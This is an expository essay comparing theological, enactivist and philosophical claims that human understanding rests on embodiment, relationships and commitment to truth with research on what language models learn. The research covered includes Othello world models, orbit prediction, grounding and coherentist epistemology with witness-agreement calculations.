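# Embodiment, relationships and commitment to reality as sources of human understanding, compared with the coherence of language models

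## What the contrast claims and who makes it

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train further on human preferences and on tasks whose answers they can check. Such models write fluent and largely consistent prose on almost any subject. Many philosophers, cognitive scientists and religious authorities hold that people understand the world because they have bodies that act in it, because other people correct and change them, and because they care whether their beliefs are true. On this view, a model has only coherence. Its statements are consistent and support or predict one another, but nothing connects them to the things they are about.

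Pope Leo XIV makes the plainest recent statement of the contrast in his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026. In paragraph 99, quoted in Esparza's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on AI* (2026), he writes that AI systems lack experiences, a body, joy and pain, and growth through relationships. They "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He describes their so-called learning as statistical adaptation. Most of the letter is about other things. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises Leo's main fears as the concentration of power, the weakening of truth and the reduction of people to data points.

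Paragraph 99 contains different kinds of claims. Nobody disputes that a chatbot has no body. Whether it feels joy is a question about consciousness and is harder to settle. Whether a chatbot therefore fails to understand the word "friendship" depends a good deal on what "from within" means. A historian can know a great deal about a war without knowing it from within, and we do not usually say that she fails to understand it.

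### The Vatican's reasons

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, explains the reasons behind the list at more length. It discusses embodiment, relationality and "relationship with the truth" under separate headings, each with both theological reasons and reasons that a non-believer could accept or test.

On embodiment, the note's theological claims are that body and soul form a single nature and that God raised the body's dignity by taking on flesh. The note also claims that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body, which would still be a thesis for psychologists without the word "spirit". On relationality, the note places the ultimate ground in the self-giving of the Trinity, but the observation that people learn with and through others does not depend on that doctrine. On truth, the note holds that intelligence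 is God's gift and that all truths find their final meaning in him. It also claims that human beings by nature want to know why things are as they are, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, whom the note cites.

The Vatican's case for the limits of AI rests mainly on the non-theological reasons. The Vatican argues that human intelligence develops as a person grows physically and psychologically, and that sensory input, emotional responses and social interactions shape it. A machine without a body learns from large datasets, which include records of human experience. In the Vatican's view, people can learn from illness, reconciliation and even a sunset, and no device that works only with data can measure up to such experiences. The Vatican's note is less consistent about whether these limits are permanent. It describes AI as "fundamentally confined" to a logical-mathematical framework, but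 the next paragraph says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

The Vatican's note objects to judging intelligence by the quality of responses regardless of the process that produces them, and it uses the Turing test as its example. Anyone who defines understanding by performance will therefore reject the argument from the start, because showing that a model lacks the human sources of understanding does not show that it performs badly. The note also holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements, so the Church's teaching on human dignity would not change if a machine did turn out to understand something.

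### Two secular versions

The cognitive scientist Vervaeke, in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, draws a similar contrast without theological premises. He distinguishes four kinds of knowing. Propositional knowing is knowing that something is the case. Procedural knowing is knowing how to do something. Perspectival knowing is knowing what it is like to be in a particular situation, and so noticing what matters in it. Participatory knowing comes from taking on a role that fits a place, while the place comes to fit the role. His example is a teacher and a classroom, which can illustrate all four kinds. A teacher knows that the class has thirty pupils, knows how to explain fractions, notices that the back row has stopped listening, and has become a certain sort of person by teaching.

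Vervaeke holds that propositions depend on a process he calls relevance realization, which means picking out the few things that matter and ignoring the rest without first checking them. He gives three arguments that this process cannot consist of propositions and rules.

- To represent an object as a cup is to select a few of its countless properties, so representation already presupposes a sense of what is relevant.
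- The proposition that today will be windy has the same logical implications for everyone, but a sailor and someone who plans to stay in and watch films will draw different ones.
- The rule "be kind" requires one thing towards a child and another towards a stranger. Further rules about when to apply the rule would need rules of their own, and the regress stops only at a skill of judgment.

Vervaeke applies the scheme to language models in his lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (2025). He grants that they have a form of general intelligence but denies that they have embodiment, caring or participatory knowing.

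The regress argument does not exclude language models by itself. Vervaeke uses "mental computation" to mean manipulating a proposition's implications according to rules, which describes the AI programs of the 1970s better than a neural network. No programmer gives a language model rules for deciding which implications of "windy" to draw, yet it will continue the sentence differently after a mention of sailing than after a mention of films. To exclude models, Vervaeke needs the further premise that things are relevant only to a being that has its own goals and must meet them to keep itself going. He does hold this premise, and it brings caring into his account, but it is also the one most open to dispute.

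Enactivists start from that premise. They hold that cognition is the activity of a living body that maintains itself by acting in its surroundings. In "Large Models of What?" (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply this view to language. They say that people who credit models with linguistic ability assume that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. They reject both assumptions and argue that language is a way of acting, with three features that models lack. The first is embodiment, since people talk with gesture, tone and timing as well as words. The second is participation, since speakers work out together what they mean. The third is precariousness, since a conversation can fail and the people in it are living beings with something to lose.

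Birhane and McGann think these features are probably incompatible in principle with current architectures. Their conclusion concerns the kind of linguistic agency humans have. It leaves open whether a model's sentence containing the word "Paris" is about the city.

The enactivist list resembles the Vatican's except in its last item, which is precariousness rather than an orientation to truth. A creature can be precarious without being oriented to truth. An animal whose life is at stake may do well by acting on a useful falsehood, such as treating every long thin shape in the grass as a snake. Having something to lose gives it a reason to avoid harmful errors, but not obviously a reason to care about harmless ones.

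### How developers train a language model

All these critics rely on some picture of how a model learns. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe the basic procedure for philosophers in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights on its internal connections, to make the correct token more probable in that context.

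The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token:

loss = −log *p*(correct next token)

Suppose the text reads "The ice was too thin to" and continues with "skate". If the network gives "skate" a probability of 0.10, the loss is about 2.30 (with natural logarithms). If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.12, the loss falls to about 2.12. The program repeats this over the whole body of text. GPT-3, a model from 2020, already had more than a hundred billion parameters, and its training text ran to hundreds of billions of words. This procedure uses only text, with no exposure to actual ice. It gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so "ice" ends up nearer to "snow" than to "invoice".

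Developers then usually train the model further. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the network towards the kind that people prefer. In mathematics or programming, a program can check the answers, and the adjustment favours those that pass. Many models also take images as input. "Statistical adaptation" is a fair description of the whole process, but the model adapts to human approval and the results of checks as well as to text. It is an open question whether human approval or the results of checks count as contact with the world.

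### The grounding problem

The suspicion that a machine could handle words perfectly and mean nothing by them is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room, following English rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. As *Machines of Meaning* (2024) retells it, someone reading the answers outside would think a fluent speaker wrote them. Searle would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he would not understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

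*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) sets out two well-known replies from defenders of AI. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and room understands Chinese. Searle denies that the whole understands any more than he does. According to the robot reply, the room would understand if it had cameras and microphones. Searle answers that these would supply "just more Chinese", meaning further symbols for him to shuffle.

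Searle's answer to the robot reply makes him hard to cite in support of the view that models lack understanding because they lack bodies. If he is right, adding a camera feed does not help, and something other than sensors has to explain why human perception is different. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* draws a modest lesson that seems about right. Nobody may simply assume that a system understands because its symbols come out in the right order, and anyone who claims that it does has to explain how. This leaves open whether such a system understands.

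In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked the narrower question of how the symbols inside a machine could have a meaning of their own, instead of one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His illustration is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each word she looks up is defined by other characters, which she then has to look up too. She can continue forever without reaching anything except more characters.

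Searle used his Chinese room argument against any attempt to build a thinking machine, whatever its design. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's target was only systems that manipulate symbols by rule. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved by connecting some symbols to the senses. One kind of inner representation would preserve the shape of what the sense organs receive, and another would pick out the features that distinguish one category from others, such as horses from other animals.

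Only some of the symbols need such a connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a paper from Harnad's group, starts from the fact that dictionaries work for people who already know enough of the words in the definitions, and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. So even on Harnad's view, a person could learn most of their vocabulary from other words, provided they had acquired a base set some other way.

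*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text, like any other set of symbols, is ungrounded. A language model differs from the dictionary learner because its text records how people use words as well as how they define them, and its vectors reflect those patterns of use. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this alone solves the grounding problem, since the model then relates numbers to other numbers instead of symbols to other symbols. They think the problem can be solved for some models, especially those trained on human feedback. They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, the relation between a word and the thing it names. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one internal item to another, and does not explain what makes the image an image of dogs.

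"Grounding" covers several relations, which is part of the difficulty. In the broadest sense, it is whatever connects words or thoughts to the things they are about. Three narrower senses match the three human sources in the contrast, and a child on a frozen pond can illustrate all three.

- *Sensorimotor grounding* is connection to the world through perceiving and acting with a body. The child has felt ice give way under her boot.
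- *Social grounding* is connection through shared attention, correction and common practices. Her father points and tells her that what she called ice is slush.
- *Answerability* is the standing of a belief that its holder treats as wrong if the facts are otherwise. She believed the ice would hold, it cracked, and she gives up the belief instead of explaining the crack away.

Coelho Mollo and Millière instead distinguish five notions of grounding. Their sensorimotor grounding is close to the sense above, and their communicative grounding, speakers' work to reach a common understanding, is a part of social grounding. Relational grounding connects words only to other words, so it belongs with coherence. Epistemic grounding links words to a store of facts, such as a database. Referential grounding is reference itself, which the other relations are supposed to help explain. None of the five corresponds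 to answerability, although the philosophers John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith make commitment to the world central to their accounts of thought.

### Four claims, and two readings of each

The contrast combines four claims: that the body grounds human understanding, that relationships ground it, that commitment to reality grounds it, and that language models have only coherence. These claims are logically independent. A robot exploring an empty planet would have a body but no relationships. A flatterer has a body and many relationships but may not care whether what he says is true. Someone could also accept all three claims about people and reject the one about models, for instance by holding that a model's words refer to things because the people who wrote its training text used them that way.

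Each claim can also be read as developmental, about how understanding in fact arises, or as constitutive, meaning that nothing could count as understanding without the feature in question. The claim about models can similarly concern what training has produced so far or what it could ever produce.

| Claim | Developmental reading | Constitutive reading |
|---|---|---|
| The body grounds | People acquire basic concepts by perceiving and acting | Nothing could have these concepts without a body that perceives and acts |
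| Relationships ground | People learn to speak and judge from others who correct them | Nothing could understand outside such relationships |
| Commitment grounds | People come to know things because they treat their errors as errors | A state that its holder would never treat as wrong is not a belief |
| Models have coherence only | Training so far has given models consistency and nothing further | No system that learns from text could have anything further |

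How the claim is read determines whether evidence about people is relevant to machines. The constitutive claim about the body implies that a chatbot, which has no body, lacks the concepts in question. The developmental claim implies nothing about the chatbot, because it did not grow up as a child does and may have acquired the concepts in another way.

Suppose researchers followed a thousand infants and found that every one of them became better at judging distances soon after starting to walk, that late walkers improved late, and that age alone did not explain the improvement. This would be good evidence that children usually learn about distance by walking. It would not be evidence that a child who has used a wheelchair from the start does not know how far away the door is. She knows this from pushing the wheels, reaching for things and seeing them look larger as she approaches. One such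 child refutes the constitutive claim about walking, but not the developmental claim.

A defender can broaden the constitutive claim from walking to any self-produced movement. This makes the claim more plausible, but the infant study no longer specifically supports it, because the study compared walkers with children who could already crawl and reach. Supporting the broader claim would take a comparison with people who have never moved themselves at all, and an argument that whatever they know about distance falls short of understanding it. The defender might instead say that walkers have a richer grasp of distance. That is a claim about degree, and it needs a task that shows the difference.

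The Vatican's passage on growth is developmental in this sense. Sensory input, emotional responses and social interactions shape human intelligence, and psychologists can study how. But the claim that no device working solely with data can measure up to lived experience is constitutive, and apart from its theology, the note supports it with little more than the remark that computation stays within a logical-mathematical framework. Vervaeke does attempt the kind of argument a constitutive claim requires. His regress concerns what any inference presupposes, not how children learn to make inferences.

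## How prediction produces coherent text and what else it produces

Developers do not train a language model for coherence directly. They lower the average of the loss described above, taken over every token in the training text:

average loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t* − 1)

The bar means "given", and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a network with a low average loss gives a fairly high probability to whole passages of the kind people write. The objective favours coherence within a single text because people's texts are mostly coherent. If a novel introduces a man as a widower, the next chapter rarely describes his wife as alive, and a network that gave such a description a high probability would usually have a higher loss.

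Coherent text requires earlier words to affect later predictions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how this happens in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its attention layers mix information from earlier tokens into each later token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

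Some predictions depend on more than a word's neighbours. Suppose the training text contains many stories like this one: "Anna puts the key in the red box and the coin in the blue box. She swaps them. The key is now in the blue". Anna swaps the objects in half of the stories and leaves them alone in the other half. The two colours are equally common in every position. When predicting the last word, a model that uses only word frequency can do no better than give each colour a probability of one half.

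| Model | Probability given to the correct colour | Loss on the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Uses word frequency only | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tracks where the key is | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tracks the key but gets it wrong in one story in twenty | 0.95, or 0.05 when wrong | 0.20 on average |

Even unreliable tracking is much better than frequency. Averaged over the story's 27 words and full stops, the gain from perfect tracking is only about 0.02 per token. But once a network has learned grammar and common phrases, much of the remaining improvement has to come from small gains like this.

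A third model could follow the rule "if the word 'swaps' occurs, give the other colour". It would do as well on these stories as the model that tracks the key, but it would fail if Anna swapped the objects twice. So a low loss can show that a network uses more than word frequency, but not what else it uses. Researchers have to look inside the network or test it on something new to find that out.

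### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a small network that they had trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the state of the whole board, which the lists did not include.

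The training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a sequence of squares such as "C4". The network had no information about the rules or about which squares are next to each other. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

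They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Theirs predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network. The probes had to combine the activations nonlinearly, since linear probes always got more than 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe works on the same network if it classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

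A probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then let the computation continue. The network's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board, as they should if it used the board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) was 0.12 per case, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, which the network cannot have encountered in training.

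The experiment is several years old and the network was tiny, but later work on Othello supports the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) studies language models trained on championship games and on about 24 million synthetic ones, and concludes that they learn the game's structure instead of only memorising patterns. The paper uses "world model" to mean a representation of a world that ideally preserves the relations between that world's parts.

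In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) qualify this result. They trained several Othello networks, then trained them further to output the board itself. When the output board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. Training on next-move prediction does little to make a network distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier result, whose error rate of 1.7% still means about one wrong square per board.

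In large models, researchers can now sometimes follow the intermediate steps of a computation. Keller and Eisenmann describe work from 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The researchers identified features, patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to a single concept, and traced how one feature led to another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these led to Austin. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not need the Texas step. When the model wrote poetry, features for possible rhyming words were active before it began the line. The method takes a lot of manual work and works only for some prompts, because many features have no clear interpretation.

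Keller and Eisenmann use such findings against the argument that predicting the next word is too simple a task to produce anything like thought. Evolution also has a simple objective, survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. The comparison shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated means, but not which means a particular network has learned, and sometimes these are not the ones a scientist would hope for.

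### Predicting orbits without the force law

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of the planets' positions at regular intervals. The transformer learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. It could also continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

The team had used Newton's laws to produce the orbits. Under his law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had relied on this law, it should have needed only a little further training to output forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in a much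 larger set of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. From five samples of the predictions, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

When Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a very simple method that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search program recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so neither the data nor the program was at fault.

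The experiment separates predicting what will happen from having a general explanation of why it happens, one that also answers other questions about the same objects. People can also predict without having such an explanation. Kepler knew that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions, but he did not have Newton's law of gravitation. We still think Kepler understood something about planets. A body would not have been enough to give the network that law, since people had bodies for a very long time before anyone discovered it.

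Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how positions were encoded by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Neighbouring intervals then start out as unrelated as two random words, and the network has to learn from the data that they are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

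Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. The networks' internal representations depended on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use only the last two, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it could use a hundred, the probe read the shape better than the force, and the network's predictions were also more accurate. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two.

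This shows that a transformer can represent force. It also shows that better prediction does not always lead towards the deeper law, because the network that predicted better relied on ellipses. The force law appeared when the researchers restricted the input available to the network, and they chose that restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The probes were also a weaker test than the one Vafa and colleagues used, since the network may not use the force to solve a new problem even if the force can be read from its activations.

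Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since, but it shows that a model can state a law and still fail to recognise a case where it applies.

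### Whether successful prediction is knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), a psychologist and a philosopher, take a middle position in *From task structures to world models*. They credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to give mostly true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks. A model gets it by inferring the task from the text. For example, the words "In summary" indicate that a summary should follow. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", in which a person draws on an inner model whose structure matches that of the world. Someone who knows that a ball is easier to balance on a box than a box on a ball has a sense of how such objects behave.

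Yildirim and Paul leave open how much worldly knowledge a model's instrumental knowledge contains. They think it might contain some because a network has too few parameters to memorise its training text and so has to compress it. Representing what produced a series of events is one very good way to compress a description of them, but there are many others. They also warn that the Othello network saw an enormous number of games from a very small world, in which every square had its own token. Ordinary language has no such set of tokens for the things it describes. They expect most models to have only partial worldly knowledge, which is good enough for most tasks and requires fewer resources than a full simulation.

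*LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, rejects even this. Its first argument is that a model is a tool. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not good at arithmetic. People use these tools to navigate and calculate, and the knowledge belongs to the people. Likewise, a language model performs our tasks and has no tasks of its own.

A system can be useful to someone else and still know things. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes and knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog also has needs and destinations of its own. But then their argument depends on whether a system has ends of its own, and calling it a tool adds little. Vervaeke and the enactivists rely on the same premise, and the Othello and orbit experiments don't test it directly.

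Goddu and colleagues' second argument concerns causes. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over, can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would stop it. Goddu and colleagues call knowledge of what would change an outcome "difference-making" knowledge, and they hold that no amount of prediction can supply it. They have a point about the terminology, since psychologists normally use "instrumental" for exactly this kind of knowledge, which animals gain from the consequences of their own actions.

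To support the wider claim, they cite evidence that children develop the concept of a cause from their own and other people's purposeful actions. That evidence concerns how children acquire the concept, but the conclusion that prediction could never be enough is about what having the concept requires. The lights on the wall are also a poor model of text, because people constantly write about what they did and what happened next. A network can therefore lower its loss by keeping track of which actions have which results. That would be second-hand causal knowledge, but much of ours is second-hand too. Most people who know that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, for example, have never tested it. The orbit network is much closer to the person watching the lights, because its data include no cases of anyone moving a planet to see what would happen.

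### How consistent models are

Yildirim and Paul give a reason to doubt that language models are coherent, which comparisons with people usually assume. In 2023 they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly all ten times. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases but fails for rare ones.

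The training objective helps to explain such contradictions. It compares each prediction with one text and never compares the answers to two versions of a question. The texts also disagree with one another. The most probable sentence about Mars in an astrology column is different from the most probable one in an astronomy textbook, so a perfect predictor of human writing would contradict itself from one text to the next. Later training on answers that people prefer, or that a program can check, pushes a model towards giving one answer, but this pressure does not come from prediction.

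Vafa and colleagues measured a similar kind of consistency in their Othello networks. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, much as the same question can be worded in different ways. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a hundred examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to two lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. Previous training did help with less arbitrary questions, raising accuracy at telling which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. The network evidently had information about the board, but this did not make it treat two routes to the same board as equivalent.

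Studies of language models report similar findings. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho, who found that models make inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it appears in different notations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report that the values models express can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. People's survey answers also shift with the wording, so some inconsistency of this kind is not unique to machines.

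Models can also make the opposite mistake and give the same answer when the facts have changed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a well-known test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and showed that GPT-3.5 often failed on changes of this sort. In 2025 Pi and colleagues traced many of these errors to a failure to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, rather than to a failure to reason about beliefs. Stating this inference explicitly corrected many of the answers.

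GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so their failures on particular questions are weak evidence about current ones. A current model's success on the same questions would also be weak evidence, because the questions and the right answers have been in print for years. A useful measurement needs new questions, each worded several ways, and a count of how often the answers conflict.

### What "merely coherent" can still mean

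*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate over whether models succeed through human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching. The Othello network fits neither description well. It represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, which is more than shallow pattern matching over lists of squares. But it has learned mainly what it needs to know about the board to predict legal moves, and it was never trained to win.

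Neither this network nor Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it infers Austin from Dallas, is "merely coherent" in the sense of only arranging words by how often they occur together. Some networks are merely coherent in another sense, because they lack a general account of what produces their data. Whether a network has one depends on how people design and train it. Freire and colleagues raise a different concern, that a model acquires even its accurate representations by predicting text rather than through action, social life or inquiry that aims at truth.

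In the story about Anna, the correct colour during training is whichever one the author wrote. If every author had been mistaken about where the key was, the network with the lowest loss would have repeated the mistake. Prediction can lead a network to represent the situation that a text describes, but training corrects the network against the text, not against the key. Training on tasks with checkable answers changes this for some subjects. For the rest, a critic can still call a model "merely coherent", meaning that its output counts as wrong only when it disagrees with what people wrote.

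## When coherence is evidence of truth

Calling a model "merely coherent" is a criticism only if coherence is poor evidence of truth. Some philosophers, the coherentists, hold that coherence is what justifies any belief. Erik Olsson explains their reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Suppose Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. She needs a reason to think she has prepared well, then a reason for that reason, and so on. Foundationalists stop this regress at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as beliefs about what one is seeing. Coherentists deny that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. In Laurence BonJour's 1985 version, a whole system of beliefs is justified first, and a single belief is justified by fitting into that system.

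BonJour lists five things that affect how coherent a system of beliefs is. The system has to be consistent. It is more coherent if it rarely includes a belief that it also makes improbable, if many strong inferences connect its beliefs, if it does not divide into unconnected parts, and if it leaves few anomalies unexplained. These criteria don't define truth, so a coherentist can agree that the belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining.

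The obvious difficulty is the isolation objection, that beliefs can be coherent without being true. A well-plotted crime novel meets BonJour's criteria quite well, though the murder in it never happened. Another novelist could write an equally coherent book with a different murderer, so we cannot choose between two incompatible systems by coherence alone. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. For BonJour, these are beliefs that occur to us without inference, such as the belief that there is a red cup on the table. Olsson points out that many of these theories then amount to a weak form of foundationalism, in which coherence strengthens beliefs that already have a little support of their own.

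### McDowell's objection and Davidson's answer

Donald Davidson's 1983 essay "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" contains the best-known statement of coherentism, that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. Brons (2016) argues in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* that, despite the essay's title, its theory is better understood as a theory of justification than of truth.

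In *Mind and World*, John McDowell turned the isolation objection against Davidson. Kertscher's *Zwei Dilemmata* quotes the book's central dilemma. The first option is Davidson's view that experience causes our beliefs but gives us no reason for them. McDowell thinks this leaves thought unconstrained by the world. The second option is that experience gives us reasons even though it involves no concepts, which McDowell rejects as the "Myth of the Given". A bare sensation isn't a claim, so it is hard to see how it could support one belief over another. McDowell's solution is that experience already involves concepts, so we can see, for example, that the cup is red.

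According to *Davison on Skepticism* (Bueno, 2005), Davidson answers the sceptic by arguing that we have to take the objects of a belief to be its causes, and that it follows from the nature of belief that most beliefs are true. If a woman says "rabbit" when rabbits run past and at hardly any other time, an interpreter has no grounds for deciding that she is expressing false beliefs about teapots. If someone seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have misidentified their beliefs. Davidson later added that determining which cause is relevant requires a second person who responds to the same thing.

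Davidson's argument answers someone who fears that all our beliefs might be false. It does not answer McDowell's question of how seeing a rabbit gives the woman a reason to believe that one is there. Davidson's coherentism is also of limited use in defending language models, because it assumes that the world causes our beliefs through our senses. The immediate cause of a model's sentences about rabbits is other sentences about rabbits. Whether the rabbits those sentences describe also count as causes depends on whether models inherit reference from human writers.

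Two philosophers of media disagree about what follows. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, holds that a model builds "a representational world within" instead of referring to the world outside it. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses another of Davidson's arguments against her. He argues that if we can recognise the model's output as language, we can translate much of it, so it makes little sense to say that it describes a separate world. Fazi replies that Davidson misdescribed the views he was attacking, and that ways of organising ideas can differ without blocking communication. Even if Denson is right that a model's words are about our world, much of what it says about that world could be false.

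### Calculating what agreement adds

Before BonJour, the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness may be fairly unreliable, but they are very unlikely to all make up the same falsehood. A small model shows when this reasoning works.

A question has ten possible answers, and one of them is true. At the start each has a probability of 0.1. A witness names the true answer with probability 0.4 and each of the nine false ones with probability 0.6/9, or about 0.067. If two independent witnesses give the same answer, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is true:

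*P*(true | both name it) = (0.1 × 0.4²) / (0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.016 / 0.020 = 0.8

One report alone gives a probability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06), or 0.4. Before any reports, the odds that the answer is true are 1 to 9. A witness is six times as likely to name an answer if it is true as if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by six. Two reports make them 36 to 9, and a third makes them 216 to 9, a probability of 0.96.

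The result changes a great deal with what we assume about the witnesses:

| Witnesses | One report | Two that agree | Three that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right four times in ten, errors scattered | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Independent, right one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right four times in ten, but the others copy the first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right four times in ten, and all who err make the same error | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

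A witness who is right one time in ten is no better than a random guess, and agreement between random guesses adds no evidence. A copied report also adds none, because the second witness would have repeated the first whether or not the first was right. Partial copying gives a result in between. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, agreement raises the probability that they are right only to about 0.47.

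In the last row, everyone who is mistaken shares one misconception, but we don't know which answer is the misconception. Agreement among witnesses is then evidence against the answer they agree on, because six witnesses in ten hold the misconception and only four know the truth, so a group that agrees is more likely to be wrong than right.

Lewis and BonJour disagreed about the second row. Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility, while BonJour thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses would be evidence even if they had none. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 proved Lewis right on the usual definitions. If one report leaves the probability of an answer unchanged, the witness is equally likely to give that report whether the answer is true or false. If the witnesses are independent, the probability that both give it is the product of their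 individual probabilities, so it is also the same either way. The two reports together therefore leave the probability of the answer unchanged.

Coherentists have questioned both definitions. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, asks whether the need for individual credibility counts against coherentism. On his reading, BonJour meant only that a single report has an even chance of being true. But with ten possible answers, such a report raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, so the witness already provides useful evidence. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, gave up his earlier argument and proposed a weaker definition of independence.

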